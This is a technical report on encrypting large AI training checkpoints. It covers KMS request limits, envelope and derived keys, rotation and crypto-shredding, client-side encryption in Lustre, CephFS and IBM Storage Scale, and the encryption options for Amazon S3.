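Azure's ordinary vaults have low published request limits, but a job can avoid most of the resulting delay when saving. RSA encrypts with a public key, which doesn't need to be secret, and decrypts with a private key, which does. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault throttling guidance* therefore recommends keeping a copy of the public key and wrapping locally. The job then makes no calls to the vault during a save, so the KMS log has no record of it. Unwrapping at restart still needs the vault. Spreading the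 calls over several vaults helps, but the limit for the whole subscription is five times the limit for one vault.

Restarting takes at least as many calls as saving, and often more. If the run resumes on 6,144 processes instead of 8,192, the new shard boundaries no longer match the old ones, and many processes need data from two old shards. If the data is divided into equal consecutive parts, restarting takes 12,288 calls, 50% more than saving. In case B, 512 processes write the checkpoint. If 8,192 processes then load it, every process needs a key, so the KMS may have to unwrap each key 16 times.

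### Making fewer calls

One process can request a single data key for the whole checkpoint and send it to the others. Microsoft recommends this pattern when many nodes need the same secret, and advises keeping the secret only in memory. The KMS then handles only one call, but the key crosses the cluster's network and is left on every node. The job should encrypt the key in transit, because the backend network between GPUs often carries unencrypted traffic.

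A key per node is a good compromise if the team wants separate keys. An intruder who controls a node can usually reach all eight of its processes anyway. Sharing one key among them cuts the burst from 8,192 calls to 1,024, which fits within one second's quota for an AWS custom key store and one 10-second quota period for an Azure vault.

Fewer calls also make an unexpected unwrap much easier to notice in the audit log. At one save every 9.3 minutes, saving alone produces about 1.3 million log entries a day with a key per process, compared with about 155 with a key per checkpoint.

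#### Caching

With caching, a process keeps an unencrypted data key in memory for a while and reuses it instead of calling the KMS again. AWS suggests caching to customers who exceed their quota for new data keys. Caching works well for an evaluation service that opens the same checkpoint many times in an hour.

Caching data keys helps less in training. If checkpoints are saved every 9.3 minutes, a five-minute cache expires before the next save, while a cache that lasts longer than the interval puts several checkpoints under one key. After a crash, the new processes start with empty memory, so caching doesn't reduce the burst of calls to the key management service at restart.

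Caching also delays revocation. If an administrator withdraws access, a process with a cached key can keep decrypting until the key expires, and those reads won't appear in the KMS log. On a training node, a cached key adds little risk, since an intruder who can read the process's memory can take the current weights directly. The risk is greater on a machine that normally handles only part of a checkpoint, because its cached key may decrypt the rest.

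#### Derived keys

A key derivation function is a one-way calculation that produces new keys from an existing one. The job obtains one checkpoint key from the KMS, and then calculates

shard key = KDF(checkpoint key, run, step, shard number).

Deriving the shard keys from a single checkpoint key takes one KMS call and negligible computation. Every shard has its own key, so each process can number its nonces from zero without colliding with the others. Someone who learns one shard key can't use it to calculate the checkpoint key or the other shard keys.

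How much shard keys limit a leak depends on how the job distributes them. If every process receives the checkpoint key and derives its own shard key, a leak from any node exposes the whole checkpoint. If one process derives all 8,192 keys and sends each process only its own, a leak from any other node exposes only that node's shards. The process that holds the checkpoint key then becomes the most valuable target, and the KMS log no longer shows which shards anyone opened.

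Deriving all of a run's keys from one run key would save even more calls to the key management service. But a run that rewound and saved step 12,000 a second time would derive the same keys and reuse the same nonces to encrypt different weights. The derivation therefore needs a new random value at every save, which the job can store unencrypted with the checkpoint.

For most large runs, the best option is probably one KMS key per checkpoint, with a single process deriving the shard keys. This arrangement needs one KMS call per save and keeps most of the protection of separate keys.

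### The Fireworks scheme

Fireworks AI, which fine-tunes and serves models for customers, documents its use of envelope encryption for checkpoints in production. The customer keeps a wrapping key in its own KMS at AWS, Google or Microsoft, and lets Fireworks call only Encrypt and Decrypt on it. Fireworks generates a 256-bit data key for each resource, such as a dataset or a checkpoint, and has the customer's KMS wrap it. Fireworks then encrypts the files with AES-256-GCM before writing them to storage, and stores the data key only in wrapped form.

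Fireworks authenticates to the customer's KMS with short-lived tokens instead of a permanent password. Each token identifies the customer's Fireworks account, and the customer's cloud rejects tokens issued for any other account. This prevents another Fireworks customer from using Fireworks' access to reach the key.

Fireworks keeps unwrapped keys in memory for about five minutes. If the customer disables the wrapping key, new jobs fail immediately and running jobs stop when their cached key expires. The same happens if the KMS is unreachable for longer than the key stays cached. Five minutes is a sensible compromise because it lets running jobs survive a short network fault without leaving a revoked key usable for hours.

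The scheme uses the customer's key to protect datasets and intermediate checkpoints, including the shards of distributed checkpoints, but not yet the final model weights, which are usually the most worth stealing. Fireworks AI lists encryption of the final weights as coming soon. It has already extended the system, which supported only AWS keys and one type of fine-tuning according to an earlier version of its documentation.

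All of this applies to LoRA jobs, which train a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their checkpoints are far smaller than 14 TB, and the documentation gives no timings. The scheme shows that a company can run envelope encryption as a routine service, but it provides little evidence about thousands of processes saving at once.

### Rotation and leaked data keys

Rotation means replacing the wrapping key, on a schedule or because someone may have misused it. Usually, the KMS creates a new version of the key, wraps new data keys with it and keeps the old version for unwrapping older ones. The stored checkpoints don't change. AWS can rotate keys automatically and recommends this over on-demand rotation, which it limits to 25 times per key.

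To retire the old wrapping key altogether, the team has to rewrap every data key that depends on it, so the work grows with the number of keys. A 54-day run that saves every 9.3 minutes and keeps everything has about 8,400 checkpoints. With one key per checkpoint, rewrapping takes about a second at 10,000 calls per second. With one key per process per checkpoint, rewrapping the 68 million keys takes almost two hours at that rate, or about two days in a single Azure vault with a software key.

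Rewrapping does not protect against someone who copied the old wrapped keys unless the old wrapping key is then disabled. Fireworks advises retiring that key only once no data depends on it, which is easy to misjudge if an archive still holds copies of old checkpoints with their original wrapped keys.

Rewrapping doesn't help once a data key has leaked. It changes the encryption around the data key, but the key and the checkpoint's ciphertext stay the same, so the leaked key still decrypts the checkpoint. The team has to decrypt the checkpoint, encrypt it again with a new data key and delete every old copy. At 233 GB/s, rewriting one 14 TB checkpoint takes a minute. If one key covered the whole 54-day run, rewriting all of its checkpoints would take almost six days, so it would be more sensible to delete most of them.

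Even re-encrypting every checkpoint with a new key protects only against a thief who has the old key but hasn't yet copied the files. If someone may have both, the team should treat the model as stolen.

### Revoking access and deleting keys

An administrator can revoke access by changing a policy, withdrawing a grant or disabling the wrapping key. The change may take a short time to reach every part of the KMS. It affects only future unwrap calls, so anyone who has kept an unwrapped data key can still use it. Revocation therefore also depends on jobs erasing their unwrapped keys promptly, which the KMS can't check.

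Permanently deleting the wrapping key makes every encrypted copy of the checkpoints unreadable, including backups and forgotten copies on local disks, because nobody can unwrap the data keys without it. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using CMEKs* calls this crypto-shredding and lists it as a way to remove data selectively after a security incident. For large checkpoints, it is much quicker than finding and erasing every file. It doesn't affect copies that were never encrypted, or copies whose unwrapped data key someone has kept.

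If a laboratory uses one wrapping key for everything, it can't shred a single run by destroying that key without shredding all the others. Deleting only that run's wrapped data keys is unreliable, because each copy of a shard is probably stored with its own copy of the wrapped key. Using a separate wrapping key for each run solves this and adds very little work.

Permanently deleting a key by mistake would make its checkpoints unreadable, so cloud providers build in a delay. In Azure's Managed HSM, a deleted key remains recoverable for 7 to 90 days, with 90 as the default. Microsoft recommends that production systems also use purge protection, which prevents anyone, including Microsoft, from permanently removing the key before that period ends. A team that wants to destroy a leaked checkpoint must then wait up to 90 days for the key to be permanently deleted, and should revoke all access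 to the key in the meantime.

Microsoft advises customers to back up their Managed HSM regularly and to divide the keys that protect its recovery file among at least three people. These backups can save a training run after a disaster, but they can also restore a wrapping key that the team meant to destroy, so crypto-shredding is complete only when every backup containing the key is gone.

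## Client-side encryption in Lustre and other parallel file systems

Lustre can encrypt checkpoints without any change to the training software. The Lustre client, which runs on each training node, encrypts file data before sending it to the storage servers and decrypts it when reading it back. PyTorch and Orbax write files as usual, and the encryption also covers the index and bookkeeping files that PyTorch's own hook leaves readable.

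General-purpose encryption layers, which sit on top of a mounted file system, work badly with Lustre. Buisson (2018), a developer at Whamcloud, the Lustre division of the storage company DDN, tested two of them. With eCryptfs, 40 of 475 functional tests failed. eCryptfs also cached file information without checking whether another machine had changed the file, so it is unsuitable for storage shared by many nodes. With EncFS, 35 of the 475 tests failed, including some for direct I/O and long file names.

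Whamcloud instead built encryption into the Lustre client with fscrypt, the Linux kernel's library for encrypting files and names inside a file system. According to *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2022), Lustre 2.14 could encrypt file contents, and version 2.15 could also encrypt file names. The client can use either the kernel's own fscrypt or llcrypt, a copy that comes with Lustre, and the choice affects speed.

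### From the master key to a single page

Each encrypted directory tree has one master key. For AES-256-XTS it is 64 bytes long, because XTS needs a key twice the usual length. Buisson (2020), in *lustre*, documents how the client encrypts a file with it:

1. When a process creates the file, the client generates a random 16-byte nonce and stores it unencrypted in the file's metadata.
2. The client derives the file's own key from the master key and the nonce: file key = HKDF-SHA512(master key, label, nonce). The label is a fixed string that keeps file keys separate from other derived keys.
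3. The client divides the file into blocks the size of a memory page, usually 4,096 bytes, and encrypts each one with AES-256-XTS. The block's number within the file serves as the initialization vector.

HKDF-SHA512 is a standard key derivation function, so a leaked file key exposes only that file. A case A node's 13.7 GB shard has about 3.3 million pages, all encrypted with the same file key. A job can read any part of the shard by decrypting only the pages it needs.

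Rewinding a run is safe as long as every save creates new files, because each new file gets a new nonce and therefore a new key. If the job overwrites an old file in place, the nonce stays the same, and someone who kept both versions of the ciphertext could see which 16-byte blocks had not changed. This reveals little about a full training run, where almost every number changes between saves, but it could show which layers a fine-tuning job has frozen.

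### Unlocking the directory on every node

In fscrypt, each file's key is derived from a master key rather than wrapped and stored with the file, partly because wrapped keys take up more room in a file's metadata. Envelope encryption applies to the master key, which a command-line tool, also called fscrypt, wraps outside the kernel. The tool stores the wrapped copies in a `.fscrypt` directory at the root of the Lustre file system.

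In the University of Tübingen's instructions for its Lustre system, each user in a shared project creates a "protector", a key secured with the user's password. A group administrator then adds the protector to the "policy" for the encrypted directory, which lets the user unlock the directory. The team can change a password or add a user without encrypting the files again. To replace the master key, however, the team would have to re-encrypt the files by copying them into a new directory with a new key, because the 2020 documentation describes no way to rotate the master key.

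In the university's example for batch jobs, a script pipes a password file into the unlock command, runs the job and locks the directory again. The example uses one node, but a job on 1,024 nodes has to unlock the directory on each of them because every client has its own keyring. The password file is a weak point because it can't be inside the encrypted directory, and if it is elsewhere on the same Lustre system, the storage operator can read it and unwrap the master key.

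A training job could instead have a KMS wrap the master key. When the job starts, each node would unwrap the key through the KMS and pass it to the kernel. Case A would then need 1,024 KMS calls at startup and none during saves, because the clients derive new file keys without the KMS. Because the master key covers the whole run, leaking it would expose every checkpoint.

To limit that damage, the job can create a separate directory with a new master key for each checkpoint. The parent directory then has to stay unencrypted, because fscrypt doesn't allow a second policy inside an encrypted tree. Every writing node also needs the new key before the save can start, so one process should probably fetch it and send it to the others.

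### How writes and reads pass through the client

A normal write first goes to the page cache, the part of main memory where Linux keeps recently used file data. The cached pages are unencrypted, so programs on the node can use the file as usual, including by mapping it into memory. Encryption happens later, when the client prepares a request to a storage server. Buisson (2019), in *Lustre Client Encryption*, describes the sequence:

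1. The client allocates an extra page, called a bounce page, for each page in the request.
2. It encrypts the cached page into the bounce page and leaves the cached page readable.
3. It sends the bounce pages to the server in a remote procedure call (RPC).
4. The server writes the data to disk exactly as it arrived.

When the client reads a file, the server returns encrypted pages and the client decrypts them in place. Reads therefore need no bounce pages, which probably helps explain why encryption slowed reads less than writes in Whamcloud's first measurements.

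The master key and the file keys stay on the clients, so an intruder who reads all the memory of a Lustre server sees the file contents only as ciphertext.

The client sends whole encrypted pages, even when the last page of a file contains only a few bytes. It also tells the server how many bytes to subtract so that the file keeps its correct length. The padding adds less than one page per file, which is negligible for a checkpoint.

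In the 2019 design, the client encrypts the pages of a request one after another, so several processor cores can share the work only if several requests are in progress. A node with eight writing processes is likely to have more requests in progress than a node with one. Buisson thought at the time that the client was not encrypting aggressively enough, and raised the possibility of dedicated encryption threads.

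Clusters that mix processor types may also have different page sizes, for example 4 KiB on x86 nodes and 64 KiB on some Arm nodes. A November 2020 patch by Buisson in *sec* adapts the encryption code for clients with different page sizes.

### Direct I/O

Direct I/O moves data between a program's memory and the storage system without using the page cache. It suits checkpoints because a training job writes each byte once and rarely reads it back soon after, so caching brings little benefit.

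Files encrypted with fscrypt traditionally did not support direct I/O because the data had to be encrypted and decrypted (Biggers, 2022, *fscrypt*). Lustre's first documentation, from June 2020, described the same restriction. If a program requested direct I/O on an encrypted file, the client instead used buffered I/O (the normal path through the page cache).

Whamcloud removed this restriction in November 2020. The difficulty was that fscrypt expects pages from the page cache, which record the file they belong to and their position in it. The client needs the position to determine the initialization vector. The patch by Buisson (2020), in *lustre*, adds the same information to the pages the client already uses for its RPCs, so the encryption code can process them like cached pages. This is safe because only the thread doing the direct I/O can access those pages. Direct writes still need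 bounce pages, since encrypting in place would overwrite the program's data.

#### Hybrid I/O

Newer versions of Lustre can automatically use buffered I/O for small operations and direct I/O for large ones (Vef, Farrell and Qian, 2026, *Status of Lustre's Hybrid I/O*). By default, the switch happens at 2 MiB for writes and 8 MiB for reads. The feature was optional in Lustre 2.16 and has been on by default since 2.17.

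Vef and colleagues show that large writes rose from 1.2 GiB/s with buffered I/O to 19.6 GiB/s with hybrid I/O. When many processes on one client wrote to a shared file in 4 MiB pieces, the rate rose from 1.3 to 67 GiB/s. The presenters advise looking at the trends rather than the exact numbers.

It is unclear whether encrypted files get the same benefit. Vef and colleagues do not mention them, and neither does the hybrid I/O entry in Lustre Wiki's *Lustre 2.17.0 Changelog*. Support is plausible because the direct path has handled encrypted files since 2020, but hybrid I/O relies on a newer form of direct I/O that accepts data at any memory address, and the 2020 patch predates it. Lustre 2.17 added statistics for hybrid I/O, so a site can write a large encrypted file and check which path the client used.

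#### GPUDirect Storage

NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage transfers data between GPU memory and storage without copying it into the node's main memory. Lustre's encryption runs on the CPU and works on pages in main memory, so the two designs conflict. The Lustre 2.17.0 changelog lists GPUDirect support for one more type of network driver, with no mention of encrypted files.

Until a vendor documents the combination, it is safest to assume that it doesn't work. A site that wants to try it should write a file with known contents and then look at the raw data on the storage server, because a write can succeed even if the client didn't encrypt the data.

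### Whamcloud's benchmark

Whamcloud measured the overhead of encryption in 2022 with a release candidate of Lustre 2.15. The test used one client with a 20-core Intel Xeon 6230 processor at 2.1 GHz, 192 GB of memory and an EDR InfiniBand adapter, which carries at most 12.5 GB/s. The storage was a DDN ES400NVX system with 20 NVMe drives. The client encrypted file contents with AES-256-XTS.

| Operation | Loss in the first measurements | Loss with a pool of bounce pages |
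|---|---|---|
| Writes | 30–35% | 5–10% for writes of at least 1 MB, 15% for small writes |
| Reads | 20–25% | Under 10% |
| Creating, checking and removing files | Not given | 5% |

The first column is for sequential reads and writes. Buisson also gives a 20 percent loss for the unoptimized code in a separate comparison, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The improvement came from keeping a pool of bounce pages ready instead of allocating new ones for every request. Most of the original write slowdown therefore probably came from managing memory, as in CryptoTensors, and only a small part from AES itself.

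The faster code reached users in Lustre 2.15.2, as Buisson announced at a second conference that year in *Lustre Client Encryption* (2022). In 2022 it worked only with llcrypt, the library that comes with Lustre. Clients that used the kernel's own fscrypt first needed a kernel change. A team that sees losses near 30 percent should therefore check which library its clients use.

These are a vendor's measurements on a single client, and they are several years old. Whamcloud presented the same results again in 2023. The 2026 measurements of hybrid I/O used much faster clients but did not include encryption. The University of Tübingen warns its users that they may lose up to 30 percent of their speed, depending on the workload, but gives no measurements.

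The percentages may not hold on a faster client. Suppose the 2022 client wrote 10 GB/s without encryption and lost 10 percent with it. Encryption would then have added about 0.011 seconds per gigabyte. If it added the same time on a client that writes 20 GB/s, the speed would fall to 16.4 GB/s, a loss of 18 percent. A newer processor with more cores would reduce the added time, so the loss could be smaller and would have to be measured on the actual nodes.

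### What remains readable

Encryption in Lustre does not hide file sizes, permissions, timestamps or extended attributes. *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the same limits for the underlying library. A 14 TB checkpoint directory suggests a model with about 1 trillion parameters, and the timestamps show how often the run saves and when it was interrupted.

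File names are also readable unless an administrator turns on name encryption. Lustre 2.15 introduced this feature, but version 2.15.2 turned it off by default. Directory names often contain the run name and training step, so a laboratory that wants to keep these confidential has to turn on name encryption before it creates the directory. Files and directories from Lustre 2.14 keep their readable names after an upgrade, and so do new files in those directories.

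The client uses the same initialization vector to encrypt every file name in a directory, so two names with the same first 16 characters also have the same beginning when encrypted. The names of checkpoint shards often differ only in a number at the end, so an observer could tell that the files belong together, though their sizes would probably reveal this anyway.

### What an attacker on the servers can change

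The client can't detect altered ciphertext because AES-XTS does not authenticate data. Changing a 16-byte block of ciphertext turns only that block to noise when the client decrypts it. Adiantum, another cipher that fscrypt supports, would turn the whole page to noise, which is easier to notice in a checkpoint, but it doesn't authenticate data either.

An attacker can also replace a new shard with an older one. The older file includes its own nonce, so if both files use the same master key, the client derives the correct file key and returns valid but outdated weights. The key derivation doesn't include the training step, which would reveal the swap in the chunked format described earlier.

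Using a separate master key for each checkpoint makes this attack harder. fscrypt rejects a file whose policy differs from its directory's, so the attacker would have to replace the entire checkpoint directory. The job can detect the replacement by checking the directory's key identifier, a 16-byte value that fscrypt derives from the master key and stores unencrypted.

The same check protects against a more serious attack, in which someone who controls the servers tries to remove the encryption setting from the top directory so that clients write the next checkpoint unencrypted. The 2020 documentation describes fscrypt's protection against such downgrades as limited and recommends that systems with verified boot validate the policies of top-level directories before using them. A training job should do this before its first save and after every restart.

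Lustre encryption makes it harder to plant malicious code in PyTorch's index file. Without the key, an attacker can damage the encrypted index or replace it with an old one, but can't write chosen contents into it. But the attacker could try to substitute an unencrypted directory that contains a malicious index, so the job still needs the signed manifest.

### Existing checkpoints and renamed files

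A directory must be empty when the team sets it up for encryption, so to encrypt existing checkpoints, the team has to copy them into a new encrypted directory and delete the originals. The University of Tübingen warns that the deleted data may be recoverable from the drives, especially SSDs, even after overwriting. Writing checkpoints to an encrypted directory from the start avoids this problem.

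Some checkpoint software saves to a temporary directory and renames it when the save is complete, so that a job never loads a partial checkpoint. In Lustre, renaming into an encrypted directory fails if the temporary files are unencrypted or have a different encryption policy. The standard `mv` command then copies all the data and deletes the original, which could mean writing 14 TB a second time.

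Files can move in the other direction. An encrypted file that a user renames into an unencrypted directory stays encrypted.

Lustre 2.15 also allows a node to mount only an encrypted subdirectory. This is a simple way to keep a badly configured job from saving checkpoints to an unencrypted part of the file system.

### Backup and archiving without the key

Storage administrators often back up or archive files, and ideally they should be able to do so without the users' keys. By default, fscrypt prevents this because nobody can open an encrypted file without its key, even to copy the ciphertext. Whamcloud added an exception for two of Lustre's own tools, which can move or mirror encrypted files between storage targets in the same file system without decrypting them.

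A program that backs up the ciphertext to another system also has to save the exact file length, the encrypted name and the encryption context, which includes the nonce. Without the key, a client normally shows the length rounded up to a whole encryption block and only part of a long encrypted name, and it doesn't show the context.

*Backup/restore of fscrypt files and directories*, which Lustre's developers sent to the Linux kernel community in February 2023, proposes a way to back up and restore encrypted files. A special file attribute would hold all the information missing from the ciphertext. A modified version of the archiving program tar would save the attribute with the ciphertext and write both back during a restore. The main danger is corruption, because writing even one byte to the raw file damages the decrypted data.

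The kernel developers responded cautiously. *Lustre Client Encryption* (Buisson, 2023) reports that they focus mainly on Android and ChromeOS devices, where backups are either unencrypted or encrypted again with a key derived from the user's password. They wanted a solution covering every encryption mode and file type from the start, while Whamcloud wanted to begin with ordinary files and directories. Whamcloud went ahead with a proof of concept that reads and writes the encrypted files through the servers' local file system.

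The feature does not appear to have reached users by Lustre 2.17.0. Dilger's *Lustre 2.17 and Beyond* includes it in a September 2025 roadmap for versions 2.17 and 2.18, but the 2.17.0 changelog doesn't list it.

Archiving with the key has made more progress, and by 2023 Whamcloud had merged support for it into Lustre's development branch. However, the machine that copies the files needs the key, and unless something encrypts the data again, a laboratory that encrypts its checkpoints on Lustre could still leave readable copies in its tape archive.

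Checkpoints that the training job has encrypted itself don't have this problem. Lustre stores them as ordinary files that contain ciphertext, so any backup program can copy them. This is a good reason to use job-level encryption for the few checkpoints a laboratory intends to keep for years, even if Lustre encrypts the rest.

### CephFS and IBM Storage Scale

CephFS, Ceph's file system, also uses fscrypt, so its protection is very similar. According to Ceph, the client does all the encryption, and the servers have no information about keys or policies. A directory must be empty when encryption is set up, file sizes and timestamps remain readable, and files cannot be backed up without the key. The Linux kernel has included this support since version 6.6. CephFS clients that run outside the kernel need a special version of the fscrypt tool and support fewer ciphers. Direct I/O is less developed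 than in Lustre. A patch for the kernel client, *ceph* (Layton, 2022), sends direct I/O on encrypted files through the ordinary synchronous path because the direct path could not encrypt. Old clients are another risk in a large cluster, because a client without fscrypt support can still perform some operations on encrypted files, which Ceph does not support and advises against. An administrator should therefore upgrade every node before encrypting a shared directory.

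IBM Storage Scale, formerly called Spectrum Scale and GPFS, has built-in encryption that connects to external key servers. According to IBM's *Encryption*, from the documentation for release 5.0.0, the system encrypts file data but not metadata, and decrypts the data on its way to the reader. When several clusters share files, the remote nodes need their own key-server configuration and access to the key servers. This suggests that the nodes using the files obtain the keys themselves. A laboratory therefore doesn't need to write scripts to distribute keys, as it would with Lustre. Deleting the master keys from the key server crypto-shreds the files. The encryption protects against theft or careless disposal of disks, and against ordinary users on a shared cluster, but IBM states that it can't protect against malicious acts by a cluster administrator.

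## Client-side encryption and customer-supplied keys in object storage

An object store such as Amazon S3 keeps each file as an object in a named container called a bucket, and programs read and write objects through web requests. S3 encrypts every new object by default, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default*, so a checkpoint on its drives is ciphertext even if the customer does nothing. The customer can choose which machine encrypts the data and who supplies the key. The example here is the 27 GB shard that each of case B's 512 processes writes as one object.

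### One upload under three arrangements

SSE-KMS is server-side encryption with a wrapping key in AWS's key management service. The job sends the readable shard to S3 over TLS. S3 gets a data key from the KMS, encrypts the shard, stores the wrapped data key with it and discards the unwrapped copy. When a job downloads the shard, S3 sends the wrapped key to the KMS to be unwrapped, then decrypts the shard and returns it. The job never handles a key, though it needs permission to use the wrapping key.

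By default, S3 calls the KMS for each object. With an optional bucket key, S3 instead obtains one intermediate key for the bucket and uses it for a limited time to protect the data keys of many objects, so most of the 512 uploads need no KMS call. The KMS log then contains less information about who opened which shard.

With SSE-C, the customer supplies the encryption key. The job generates a 256-bit key and sends it to S3 with the plaintext shard. S3 encrypts the shard and removes the key from memory. According to AWS, S3 keeps only a salted HMAC of the key, a kind of fingerprint for checking the key in later requests. To read the shard, the job sends the key again, and S3 decrypts the data before returning it.

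The Amazon S3 Encryption Client is an open-source library that replaces the ordinary S3 client in the job's code. It obtains a data key and a wrapped copy of that key, encrypts the shard on the training node, discards the data key and uploads the ciphertext with the wrapped copy. According to AWS's *Client-side and server-side encryption*, S3 can't detect that the object is already encrypted, so it adds its own encryption to the ciphertext.

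| Stage | SSE-KMS | SSE-C | S3 Encryption Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the training node | Readable shard | Readable shard and key | Readable shard and data key |
| Inside the TLS connection | Readable shard | Readable shard and key | Ciphertext and wrapped key |
| In S3 during the upload | Readable shard and data key | Readable shard and key | Ciphertext and wrapped key |
| In S3 afterwards | Ciphertext and wrapped key | Ciphertext and salted HMAC of the key | Ciphertext and wrapped key |
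| In S3 during a download | Readable shard and data key | Readable shard and key | Ciphertext and wrapped key |

With SSE-C, the storage service receives both the data and the key. The name "customer-provided keys" makes this easy to miss, as does AWS's *Understanding Amazon S3 client-side encryption options*, which covers SSE-C alongside two libraries that do encrypt on the client.

SSE-C offers some protection that SSE-KMS doesn't. Between requests, S3 has no key that can decrypt the shard and can't get one from a KMS. Someone who copies the stored data, or takes over S3 after the run has ended, gets only ciphertext. But an intruder who controls the servers during the run can record the key when it arrives. Uploading the 27 GB shard in 8 MiB parts takes about 3,260 requests, and the job has to send the key with each one. If the whole run uses one key, an intruder who records any of these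 requests can decrypt every checkpoint.

SSE-C also leaves key management to the customer. S3 doesn't record which key belongs to which object, and a customer who loses a key loses access to the object it encrypts. The training job can build its own envelope encryption by getting a data key from a KMS, sending the unwrapped copy to S3 with the shard, and keeping the wrapped copy. This solves the problem of storing keys but still exposes them to S3.

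With SSE-C, the training job needs no encryption code because S3 encrypts and decrypts the data. Parallel uploads and partial reads therefore work as they do for ordinary objects. The S3 Encryption Client keeps the data key away from S3, but it restricts both operations.

### Where the S3 Encryption Client keeps the wrapped key

The client uses a separate data key for every object, so a case B save needs 512 KMS calls, and bucket keys can't reduce that number. By default, the client stores the wrapped key in the object's metadata, a small set of labels that S3 keeps with each object. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* describes the alternative of storing it in an instruction file, a second, small object with the same name plus the ending `.instruction`.

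Storing the wrapped key in object metadata is simpler because the key always stays with the shard, but changing an existing S3 object's metadata requires rewriting the object. Ordinary rotation doesn't require this, but a team that wants to retire a wrapping key completely would have to rewrite all 14 TB of a checkpoint to replace 512 wrapped keys. With instruction files, it would rewrite 512 small objects. The Java client has a function for rewriting instruction files, and it can also create an extra one for a partner, with the data key wrapped under the partner's public key.

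When the wrapping key is in AWS KMS, the client can attach an encryption context. The client stores a readable copy of the context in the object's metadata, but the job shouldn't take the expected run and step from that copy.

The wrapping keys a job can use depend on its programming language. The Java client accepts an RSA key pair as well as KMS keys, and a job that has only the public half of the pair can encrypt checkpoints but not decrypt them. However, most training software is written in Python, and the Python client accepts only KMS keys. Under AWS's setup instructions, the Python client needs permission both to generate data keys and to decrypt.

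### What the client can do with a 27 GB shard

The table shows other differences between the Java and Python clients that matter for large shards. It combines AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client for Java examples* and *Amazon S3 Encryption Client for Python examples*, both for version 4.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Multipart upload | A low-level interface, and a high-level one that encrypts locally and then passes the data to a separate upload library | Automatic for files of 8 MB or more |
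| Reading part of an object | Possible, but without authentication | Not supported |
| Largest object it will verify before releasing data | 64 MB by default | No stated limit, but the whole object must fit in memory |
| Releasing data before verification | Optional | Optional |

#### Uploading

AWS's *Uploading and copying objects using multipart upload in Amazon S3* explains that ordinary clients can split an object into parts and upload them independently, in any order. But the low-level interface of the Java encryption client requires parts to be uploaded one after another because encrypting each block depends on context from the block before it, according to AWS's *Class S3EncryptionClient*, which predates version 4. The version 4 guide still requires the job to mark the last part so that the client can finish the encryption, which suggests that the design hasn't changed.

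The restriction comes from the library, not from AES-GCM. GCM numbers its blocks, so a program can start encrypting at any position and combine the results into one tag at the end. The encryption uploader in AWS's SDK for PHP V3 uploads up to five parts at a time by default.

AWS's *Horizontal Scaling and Request Parallelization for High Throughput* recommends one concurrent request for each 85 to 90 MB/s of desired download speed. If uploads are similar, sending a 27 GB shard one request at a time takes just over five minutes, and finishing in 60 seconds requires about six concurrent requests. Case A is less affected because each of its 8,192 processes writes only 1.7 GB, which takes about 20 seconds with one request at a time.

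The Java client's high-level interface probably avoids most of this delay because it passes the ciphertext to a library designed to upload parts in parallel. AWS doesn't state whether the Python client also does this, and that client doesn't support asynchronous programming. A team should therefore time the upload of a full-sized shard before relying on the Python client.

#### Verifying before use

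The client encrypts each object in one AES-GCM operation with a single authentication tag, so when decrypting, it by default holds the whole object in memory and releases no plaintext until it has verified the tag.

With its default settings, the Java client refuses to decrypt a 27 GB shard because its limit is 64 MB. Uploads work normally, so a team could miss this until its first restart. The limit can be raised to 64 GB, according to AWS's *Supported encryption algorithms*. The Go client has a fixed limit of 63 GiB, just below the maximum for one GCM call. On a case B node, eight processes that each buffer a 27 GB shard need 219 GB of memory in total, and possibly up to twice that if the ciphertext and decrypted data are in memory at once.

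The alternative is delayed authentication, in which the client passes on decrypted data as it arrives and reports an error at the end if the tag is wrong. AWS advises against it where buffering is possible. The risk is manageable for tensors, because the job can load them into memory and wait until every tag is verified before it resumes training. The risk isn't acceptable for pickle files such as PyTorch's index, because any malicious code in them would already have run by the time the client reported the error. Those files are usually small enough to buffer.

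#### Reading part of a shard

When a run resumes on a different number of processes, a process may need only 100 MiB of a 27 GB shard. The Python client has to download and decrypt the whole shard. The Java client can fetch just the required range, but the team must first enable a setting for "legacy unauthenticated modes". The client then decrypts the range with AES-CTR, which is GCM without the tag, so it can't detect changes to the data.

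In CTR mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, so an attacker who knows the file's layout can reverse the sign of a chosen weight without changing any other. In some ways this is weaker than the AES-XTS that Lustre uses, where a change scrambles the whole decrypted block. A job that needs ranged reads should check them against its own signed hashes, with one hash for every few megabytes.

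If the requested range has the wrong format, or its start is after its end, the Java client returns the entire object. A typo in the loading code could turn a 100 MiB read into a 27 GB one.

#### Smaller objects

Splitting the job's shard into several objects reduces most of these problems. Each object then has its own tag, and the job can upload and verify several at once, but each object also needs its own KMS call. The figures below are for a whole case B checkpoint and assume that each process reads one object at a time.

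| Object size | Objects per shard | KMS calls per save | Buffer memory per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 GB | 1 | 512 | 219 GB |
| 1 GB | 28 | 14,336 | 8 GB |
| 64 MB | 428 | 219,136 | 0.5 GB |

Objects of about 1 GB are a reasonable compromise. A process uploading six at a time would finish its shard in about a minute at AWS's suggested rate, and the KMS calls would average 240 per second. Objects of 64 MB fit the Java client's default limit, but their KMS calls would use more than a third of the quota in AWS's smaller regions for the whole minute.

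A team that wants faster partial reads will do better to encrypt the shard in separately authenticated chunks inside the training job and upload them with the ordinary S3 client, which can send parts in parallel and fetch any range. The S3 Encryption Client suits smaller files that jobs always read whole better, such as exported weights split into moderately sized files.

### The key commitment flaw

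On 17 December 2025, AWS announced a weakness in its S3 encryption clients for Java, Go, .NET, C++, PHP and Ruby (*Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients*, 2025). The weakness affects objects whose wrapped key is in an instruction file.

AES-GCM doesn't guarantee that a ciphertext has only one valid decryption. Someone who chooses two keys in advance can construct a ciphertext that decrypts to different data under each key, with a correct tag both times. Cryptographers call this the "Invisible Salamanders" attack. If the wrapped key is in a separate instruction file, the attacker can replace that file to change what the reader gets without altering the encrypted object. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that the attacker needs write access to the bucket and rates the flaw as medium severity.

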